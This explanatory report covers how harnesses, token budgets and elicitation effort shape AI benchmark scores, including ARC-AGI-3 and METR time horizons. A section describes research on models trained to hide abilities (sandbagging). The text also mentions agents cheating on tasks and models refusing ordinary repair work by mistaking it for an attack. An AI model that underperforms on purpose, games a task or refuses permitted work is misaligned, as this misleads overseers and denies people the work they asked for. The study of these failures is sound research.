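The online shop's discount fault shows how each part of the setup can raise a score. Better instructions might tell the model to test its repair on several kinds of discount before it stops, since models often stop too soon. In one experiment, METR (2026) had its harness nudge agents to continue because they tended to declare a job complete before they had tried very hard. Tools let the model check things instead of guessing. If it can run the shop's code, it sees the discount disappear. Otherwise, it has to work out what would happen by reading the code.

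Context management determines what the model can still see late in a long job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of its work gets too long, the harness must drop or summarise part of it. If it drops, say, a file that calculates prices, the model has to open the file again or continue without its contents.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning text the model generates before it acts. Running several attempts in parallel raises the score if something can pick out the best one. METR (2026) describes a harness called Triframe in which, at every step, several copies of the model propose an action, other copies compare the proposals, and the harness carries out the one with the highest rating. All of this uses tokens, so a low spending limit can end the attempt early and cancel the benefit of the other settings.

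### Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, this harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the older part of a long record instead of cutting it off (compaction).

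OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features matter so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, keeping only its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

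ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
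| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize runs each setup only once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be chance, but the gaps between the two harnesses are far too large for that.

Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's score in the Standard harness, which discarded the reasoning, but hardly affected it in the Provider Adapter, which kept it. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. A tester who tried only the Standard harness would conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, but that is true only in that harness.

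ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve of these cost more. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, Astra might have scored lower with both harnesses.

### Which of the two scores should count?

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because every model faces the same conditions. It also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should solve the games through such a plain interface.

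Excluding special harnesses also keeps human help out of the score. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its testers knew, using a harness they had built by hand, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the understanding of the game behind the 97.1% score came from the people who wrote the harness.

Keeping a model's reasoning is a different kind of help because it adds no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts this distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if every customer can use them. He concedes that companies will then use different settings, which he finds acceptable if they clearly report them and the cost.

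OpenAI argues that the second kind of score is closer to what customers get, because the company uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI gains from the higher score, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the settings are documented features that any developer can turn on. A firm that uses Codex will get them automatically. A firm that connects its own software to the model without turning them on may get a result closer to the Standard one.

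The same interface can also handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it hurts them more than a model that has learned to keep thorough notes. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. The 62.7% is therefore comparable to rivals' scores in that every model was tested under the same rules, but a rival's score may be closer to that rival's best.

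ARC Prize now publishes both results. It also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

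### A case where the harness made little difference

METR measures time horizons with its own fairly simple harnesses, and critics have suspected that commercial coding tools would get better results from the same models. In February 2026, METR tested this by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-5 in Triframe with the same model in Codex. In ReAct, the simplest METR harness, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.

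METR resampled the results many times to see how much chance affected them. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance alone would give. Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in only 14.5%, so Triframe may be somewhat better for GPT-5, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Both companies build their tools mainly for people who check in on the work, and this sometimes affected how the tools behaved when no one did. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them through a script that failed to print the answers.

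The result covers two models from 2025, and finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a moderate one. In METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 also seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the choice of harness probably has some effect. But METR found nothing close to the 36-point gap on ARC-AGI-3. The most likely explanation is that a harness matters a lot when it takes away something the model depends on, and much less once it supplies the basics. All four of METR's setups let the model use tools and see the results of its actions.

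METR also checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens. Raising its limit from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the estimated time horizon.

### What a larger budget buys

On other tests the token limit matters far more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models tasks that require breaking into computer systems. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the same models succeed at that rate on tasks of roughly 14 hours.

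On both AISI's and METR's tasks, the number of tokens needed rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens and a one-hour task uses millions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the tester counts them as failures. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

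Each additional percentage point of success takes more tokens than the last. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 4 points, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds about 13, and going from 10 million to 100 million adds about another 13.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether this holds in other fields. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with much higher limits than usual and compared the results with those at limits typical of published tests. Where published limits vary, the table starts from the highest.

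| Benchmark | Content | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
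| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software gains are small partly because some published tests already allow millions of tokens. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, every model had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and a model giving medical advice has no program to run. The FrontierMath gain is the least certain, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

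Part of the gain came from a generous way of counting. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In half the runs, the harness also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to resubmit added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Only a user who can check the answers could give the model such feedback.

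The best way to use a budget also depends on the task. Splitting it among several short attempts worked best for the exam and medical questions, and worst for step-by-step computer tasks such as repairs, where every attempt can run out of budget before finishing.

### When does a person become cheaper?

Spending more on an agent may raise its score even when paying people to do the work would achieve more. In July 2026, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to be ahead on smaller budgets and people on larger ones.

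METR looked at how much human work it takes to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Based on interviews with two of them and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR estimates that cutting the time by another 1% takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

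Six models then worked on the contest alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and on computing for experiments. All six seemed to make progress, but training times vary by chance, so an agent that keeps the fastest of many changes tends to overestimate its gains (the winner's curse). METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared completely.

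The other four models made real improvements, with expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. For comparison, METR estimates that all the human work on the contest was worth about $250,000. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% by the end of its run, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%.

People overtake the agents because people's returns fall off more slowly. For the newer models, each doubling of the budget bought about the same extra speedup, as in AISI's cyber tasks. For people, the cost of each 1% of speedup has stayed roughly constant, so doubling the budget doubles the speedup. METR thinks its harness was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But it doubts that a more efficient harness would change the horizon much, because the agents' progress had nearly levelled off.

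In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), METR researcher Tom Cunningham argues that this pattern is common, and that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. AISI's results fit this pattern less well, since success on its cyber tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens. The difference may come from the tasks, because AISI's have deliberately planted solutions, whereas the speedrun requires an improvement that dozens of skilled people have missed.

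The dollar figures are rough. If 1% of speedup costs a person $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR describes the ranking as roughly stable, but at $1,000 GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus 4.8, with a horizon of $160. The experiment also did not test people and agents working together, which is how most programmers use these models.

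### A tuned model against an untuned rival

When companies compare their models with those of competitors, differences in setup can determine which model scores higher. Suppose two invented coding models, Alder and Birch, score 62% and 66% with their default settings. Alder's developer spends two weeks improving its instructions, tools and memory, which raises its score to 74%. The developer then publishes a chart showing Alder at 74% and Birch at 66%.

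Both numbers are correct, but they don't show that Alder is better. An independent team then spends two weeks tuning Birch and gets 81%. With equal tuning, Alder's 8-point lead becomes a 7-point deficit. Alder's developer had no reason to tune a competitor's model, and it knows its own model much better.

Even when two models get equal tuning, which one scores higher can depend on how much tuning they get. If two weeks of tuning had raised Birch only to 70%, Birch would lead by 4 points with default settings and Alder would lead by 4 after tuning. A firm with engineers available to tune the model should then choose Alder, and a firm that will use the default settings should choose Birch.

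Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. After its release, The Decoder reported, OpenAI answered that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Besides using different setups, the two models played different games, since OpenAI used the public ones and ARC Prize tests on a private set. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, but Sol did better on them than on the private ones, so it isn't clear which model the difference in games favoured.

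Opus 5 can also score higher with a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that the model scored 99.95% with its harness, and TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Both companies sell or promote such software, and outsiders normally have only the public games to practise on. But if these results hold up, Astra's lead of more than 30 points over Opus 5 in the Standard harness nearly disappears when each model has a harness that suits it.

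When Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

OpenAI also changed several figures in its launch announcement after publishing it. The FrontierMath score it reported for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The score it reported for Sol on a hacking benchmark doubled to 11.5%, at a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI said that most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of deliberate bias, but they show how much latitude a company has when it reports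 its rivals' scores.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. Testers still have to decide what to match. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol, so giving both models the same number of tokens means spending two and a half times as much on Astra.

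## When do tests understate what a model can do?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it plays them almost perfectly when the harness keeps its earlier reasoning. When a model scores low, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the instructions, tools or training that bring it out. In the second case, the difference between the test result and what the model could reach with more effort from the tester is called an elicitation gap.

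*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability, which means giving good answers to a representative set of tasks, and possessing it, which means that some reasonable prompt would make the model do so. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French-English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the missing ability. Good answers to one reasonable prompt therefore show that the model possesses the ability, but it may still possess the ability after a hundred prompts have failed, because the next one might work.

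*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a dangerous hidden capability. A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability if the testers tried hard to get it to succeed, and if extra effort has helped little with similar models.

### When a low score has to show that a model is safe

Some AI companies have promised to improve security or pause training if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risks, calls these promises "if-then commitments" and worries that current tests are not mature enough to support them. A low score allows the company to go ahead, so if the test understates the model's ability, the company may publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and be unable to take them back. The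 mistake is easier to correct for a buyer, who misses some useful work and can try again next month.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a company's own test result as a lower bound, because an outsider with a better harness or more computing power can exceed it. It advises companies to publish the result as such and describe how they obtained it. Companies that plan to release a model's weights should do this testing first, because they will have no control over the model afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to match its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about, rates the promise at 75%, and asks the company to explain what resources it assumes those attackers have.

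Under an early draft protocol by METR, a company adjusts its model's measured score before comparing it with a limit. Suppose a company has decided that a model able to do four-hour tasks needs extra security, and its new model can do three-hour tasks when tested. If further elicitation usually increases the length of tasks a model can do by half, the company should compare 4.5 hours with its four-hour limit, so the model needs the extra security.

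The protocol also suggested a very cautious limit of one hour, below which a substantial risk of catastrophe seemed unlikely. Models have since passed it. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR still judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because it saw no risk-critical changes in the model's design or training incentives. OpenAI likewise concluded that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement", a category in its safety rules.

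An outside tester can't easily find out whether the company knows a better way to use its model. In its work on GPT-5, METR (2025) asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Asking is sensible, but an independent finding of low risk then depends partly on what the company tells the tester.

### How METR estimates reachable performance

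METR's elicitation guidelines are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra work, without doing all of that work. The testers first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and put it in the best harness they have. They then run it on a development set, find out why it fails, and fix the most important causes by training the model or improving the harness. They can stop once they have fixed all the easy failures and dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five biggest.

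Next, they run the model on a separate test set. Someone reads every attempt that fell short of full marks, writes down why it failed, and puts the failure into one of three categories:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a refusal that a little training would remove.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea, for example.
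- A tradeoff has an easy fix that would cause trouble on other tasks. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long job, but if it checks less, it will make more mistakes elsewhere.

The testers correct all the spurious failures by fixing the cause and running the task again, patching the problem and letting the model continue, or counting the attempt as a success. They leave the real failures as they are. They may correct tradeoffs the same way as spurious failures, or try to fix them on the development set and accept any that remain.

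Suppose the test set contains 20 repairs to the software of online shops. The model gets one attempt at each, passes ten and fails ten:

| Failures | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The harness cut off the end of the task description | Spurious |
| 2 | The model refused because it mistook the job for an attack on the shop | Spurious |
| 1 | The model did half the job and suggested that someone else finish it | Spurious |
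| 2 | The model checked every step and ran out of tokens | Tradeoff |
| 2 | The model misunderstood how the shop combines discounts | Real |
| 1 | The model lost track of something it had read earlier | Real |

The uncorrected score is 50%. If the testers count the five spurious failures as successes, it rises to 75%. That is probably too high, because the model might still fail some of those tasks once the obstacles are removed. On the 15 tasks without a spurious failure, the model succeeded two-thirds of the time. If the other five are about as hard, it would pass three or four of them, for a total of about 67%. If the testers also correct the two tradeoffs and the model then passes both tasks, the same reasoning gives 80%. Rerunning the tasks takes longer than counting them as successes but gives a more reliable score.

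When they finish, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works. METR suggests checking the declaration by asking another team to beat the score.

METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation using them or confirmed by experiment that its categories of failure behave as it expects. So some failures that look spurious may persist after the supposed fix.

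### What if the failures were real?

METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate a model if testers wrongly treat failures as spurious. In the example, each real failure that they count as a success adds five percentage points to the score. If they counted all ten failures this way, they would report 100% for a model that had solved half the tasks.

The guidelines partly guard against this by saying that an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. The failure should also occur several times and mostly in the same direction. If a model always assumes its tasks are easier than they are, a sentence in the prompt might correct the habit, but a model that errs in both directions has poor judgement. The half-finished repair in the example happened only once, so it is a doubtful case by this standard. METR also advises against treating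 the browsing tool's failure on one website as an ordinary bug if the fix would need special code for that site, because it might not help anywhere else.

METR worries more about testers who want a low score, since a company could avoid costly safeguards by making its model look weak. Its guidelines therefore forbid testers from lowering the total by choosing which attempts to exclude or rerun. Testers also may not discard a success just because it is surprisingly good; they need evidence, such as long passages copied from a published solution. These rules suit a test for dangerous abilities, but they would be a bad way to produce a score for an advertisement, because they settle most judgement calls in favour of a higher score.

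Relabelling failures can change a result far more than it does in the example. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon rose from about 11 hours to over 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success.

### How large is the gap?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as giving it tools or asking it to reason step by step. The published results used many different tests, so the researchers converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

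compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the computing used to train the model, and C′ is the computing needed to train a model that does equally well without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique improves the score as much as training with five times as much computing would.

In one case, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked one. Together they beat a much larger model that had taken over 26 times as much computing to train. Training the judge took about 0.05% as much computing as the original training, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much as before.

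Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat a measured dangerous ability as a lower bound. They also conclude that developers may want a safety buffer, introducing protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

The individual figures are unreliable because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the inventors of a technique may have tested it where it looks best. The gain can also be huge because more training hardly improves the score on a particular test. They calculate a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark, and they consider some of these estimates implausibly high. Training on human feedback had a gain of over 3,900 for following instructions but didn't improve results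 on many other language tests. The review is good evidence that large improvements can be inexpensive, but it doesn't show how much further a model that already has most of them could improve.

METR (2024) measured how much further training and better tools improved GPT-4's performance on 195 fairly easy tasks for agents. GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time after its main training, and 30% of the time after OpenAI also trained it to follow instructions. METR then improved the instructions and tools, and had a separately trained model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. METR tentatively concludes that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work.

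The first gain may be overstated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the untrained version. The second may be understated, because METR had limited access to the model and the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities. OpenAI had probably put less work into dangerous abilities, so easy improvements may have remained there. The choice of harness could also easily lower performance. With the same model, two publicly available harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

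In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's further training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's own elicitation efforts improved it less. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites this work as showing that elicitation matters much more than the version of the model, but the results don't support such a strong claim. Later results vary just as widely. A larger token budget raised the length of AISI's cyber tasks that leading models could do from about 2 hours to 14, while Claude Code did no better than METR's plain harness.

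### Hiding an ability on purpose

Testers normally can't tell how much ability they have missed, because they don't know what the model could do at its best. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by training models to hide an ability, answering well when the prompt contained a password and imitating a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. The researchers then tried to recover it through further training, without using the password.

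On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred solutions. Training on one kind of problem could also recover performance on other kinds, even when each kind had its own password.

Solutions from a weaker model worked much less well. Performance often stayed far below the score with the password, however many solutions the researchers used. This is a problem for testing models that are better than the people who write the solutions. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on solutions from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

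If testers have no good solutions but can recognise a right answer, they can use reinforcement learning. This often worked too, but only if the model was sometimes right to begin with. On difficult mathematics, the model imitating the weakest model gave almost no right answers to reinforce.

A password is a simple way to hide an ability, and abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to find. In a small experiment, models that had learned the password lock from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock. The study also didn't cover what a model could gain from tools or a better harness.

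Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the same idea on a larger model, with testers who didn't know which models were underperforming on purpose. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every model that was hiding it. Some of the ordinary models also improved, which made the deliberate underperformers harder to identify. The improvement is still useful to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do.

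The training might also have taught an ordinary model something new instead of revealing what it already knew. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing the two. The difference matters for understanding the model, but it matters less for a safety decision about a model that outsiders can train, because if one example is enough to produce the ability, an attacker can supply it too.

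### Small budgets, averages and robot checks

Most benchmarks are designed to compare many models at a reasonable cost, and Kapoor and colleagues explain that this can make models look weaker than they are. Difficult tasks are expensive to run. If each task cost $1,000, about as much as the researchers' App Store experiment, a benchmark of 300 tasks would cost $300,000 per model. Benchmark developers therefore tend to use smaller tasks or set low spending limits.

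Benchmarks report averages, which understate what a model can do only if someone reads them as its best performance. To measure its best performance, evaluators can spend the same total amount of money on just a few tasks, giving each a much larger budget.

Tests can understate what a model can do when it runs into obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. An agent may meet a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), a limit on how often it can use a service, or a button that doesn't respond. A researcher can deal with these by hand in one experiment, but not across hundreds of tasks. If such obstacles block 15% of the tasks, a model that could otherwise do 80% of them will score 68%. A firm whose unattended agent meets the same obstacles will also get 68%, but a fraudster who pays someone to get past them will get 80%.

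### Can a score be too high and too low?

The same score can overstate what users get from a model and understate what the model can do. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 software repairs. If the people who run the projects accept 60% of the passing repairs, roughly the adjusted rate in METR's study of maintainers, users get 36 acceptable repairs. A specialist team then improves the harness and raises the budget, and the model passes the tests on 80. The original score is 24 points above what users got and 20 points below what the model could achieve.

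However, this comparison measures users' results by what the maintainers accept and the specialist team's results by the tests. If the maintainers also reviewed the team's 80 repairs and again accepted 60%, only 48 would be acceptable. The original score of 60 would then overstate attainable performance too. It would understate attainable performance only if the maintainers accepted more than 75% of the team's repairs, since 75% of 80 is 60. METR thinks better prompts might raise the acceptance rate in this way, but its study didn't test that.

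Contamination can also shrink the underestimate. If 15 of the original 60 successes came from remembered answers, the model would pass only 45 new tasks of the same difficulty. Adding the same 20 points would bring its score to 65, just above the published 60.

The claim that tests understate what a model can do is therefore safest when passing the test is all that matters. An attacker doesn't need a maintainer to approve the code that breaks into a computer, so all 80 successes count and the published 60 is too low. But a firm that buys the model for its programmers may find that even a specialist team can't get 60 acceptable repairs from it.

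### When everyone gets the better result

An ability that testers have to elicit becomes ordinary when users get it with default settings, at a price they are willing to pay, and without expert help. Managing long jobs is one example. METR's guidelines listed running out of room for what the model needs to remember as a real failure. Harnesses could summarise the earlier work, but Vaughan (2026) writes in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that models had not been trained to use such summaries and could lose track of the task.

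OpenAI then trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work this way. eWEEK's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch* reports that the company released the model to all Codex users. An outside team can therefore find a real failure that it has no obvious way to fix, and the failure can still disappear when the developer trains the next model.

The costs in the review by Davidson and colleagues give some idea of which improvements will spread like this. A developer pays for extra training once and can then offer the better model to all its customers. Having the model write 100 solutions and picking one makes every answer more expensive, so a company might do it for a benchmark but not for a $20 subscription. Instructions a specialist team writes for one shop's software may never help anyone else.

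Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, which keeps some abilities out of their products. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of further training removed such refusals. Anyone who can download a model's weights and train it may therefore get answers that the model still refuses to give ordinary users of the product.

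## Why might a trend be more reliable than a level?

The harness, the grader and leaked answers can all make a score differ from the performance users get, and usually nobody knows by how much. If the error is the same for every model, the change in score from one model to the next is still correct. People who make this argument about AI mostly rely on METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

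### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software work. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

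METR first has skilled professionals do the tasks, and it collected more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. For tasks that nobody completed in a timed attempt, METR uses an estimate.

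A model's time horizon measures how hard a task it can complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one.

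Next, each model attempts every task several times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. Fitting the formula to the model's results gives h and β. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

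Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6. A 480-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 60 minutes | 65% |
| 120 minutes | 50% |
| 240 minutes | 35% |
| 480 minutes | 23% |

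The curve also gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

When p is 80%, p / (1 − p) is 4 and its natural logarithm is 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio for real models.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model solves more of the longest tasks, its curve becomes flatter. Its horizon might rise to 150 minutes while β falls to 0.45. Its 80% horizon would then drop from 24 minutes to 18, even though the model is no worse at anything.

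The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every doubling has the same height and exponential growth appears as a straight line. For 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, the line showed horizons doubling about every seven months.

### What a constant error does to a forecast

Suppose METR overstates every model's horizon by the same factor c. If the true horizon is h, METR measures H = c × h, and therefore

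log2 H = log2 h + log2 c

The term log2 c is the same for every model, so it moves the whole line up by a fixed distance and doesn't change the slope, which determines the doubling time. If three models measured at 40, 80 and 160 minutes really had horizons of 4, 8 and 16 minutes, each horizon would still be double the previous one.

A forecast based on the measured line will be too early. When the chart shows a horizon of one month, the true horizon still has log2 c doublings to go. If each doubling takes T months, then

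delay = T × log2(c)

| Horizons overstated by | Delay if they double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 47 months | 24 months |

A given measurement error shifts a forecast date by less time when growth is faster. Kwa and colleagues use this argument to defend their forecast. They write that even if their measurements are off by a factor of 10, the trend implies that in under a decade AI agents will independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that now take people days or weeks.

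An error in the slope throws a forecast off by more the further ahead it extends. Growth from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which is about 52 months if each doubling takes seven months and about 30 if each takes four. That 22-month difference is about as large as the delay from a tenfold error in the level, but the delay from a constant factor stays the same in a longer forecast.

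In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote that the most important numbers were the slope and the date it implied for a one-month horizon, 2030, rather than the exact horizon of any particular model. He argued, for example, that it makes little difference whether the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, was half a second or three seconds.

A rough calculation supports him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about six years after GPT-2 and had a horizon of around 50 minutes. A line through these two models alone gives a doubling time of 5.7 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second, and 7.2 months if it was three seconds. A sixfold error at one end changes the doubling time by only about a quarter, and including the other models in the data reduces the effect further.

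### How uncertain are the levels?

A model's horizon can change severalfold depending on whose completion times are used to measure the tasks. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR's task times come from people who are new to the project, like the contractors. If the maintainers' times were the standard, a task that counts as two hours might count as 15 minutes, and models' horizons would be shorter. The slope of the trend would stay the same as long as the maintainers were faster by about the same factor on long tasks as on short ones.

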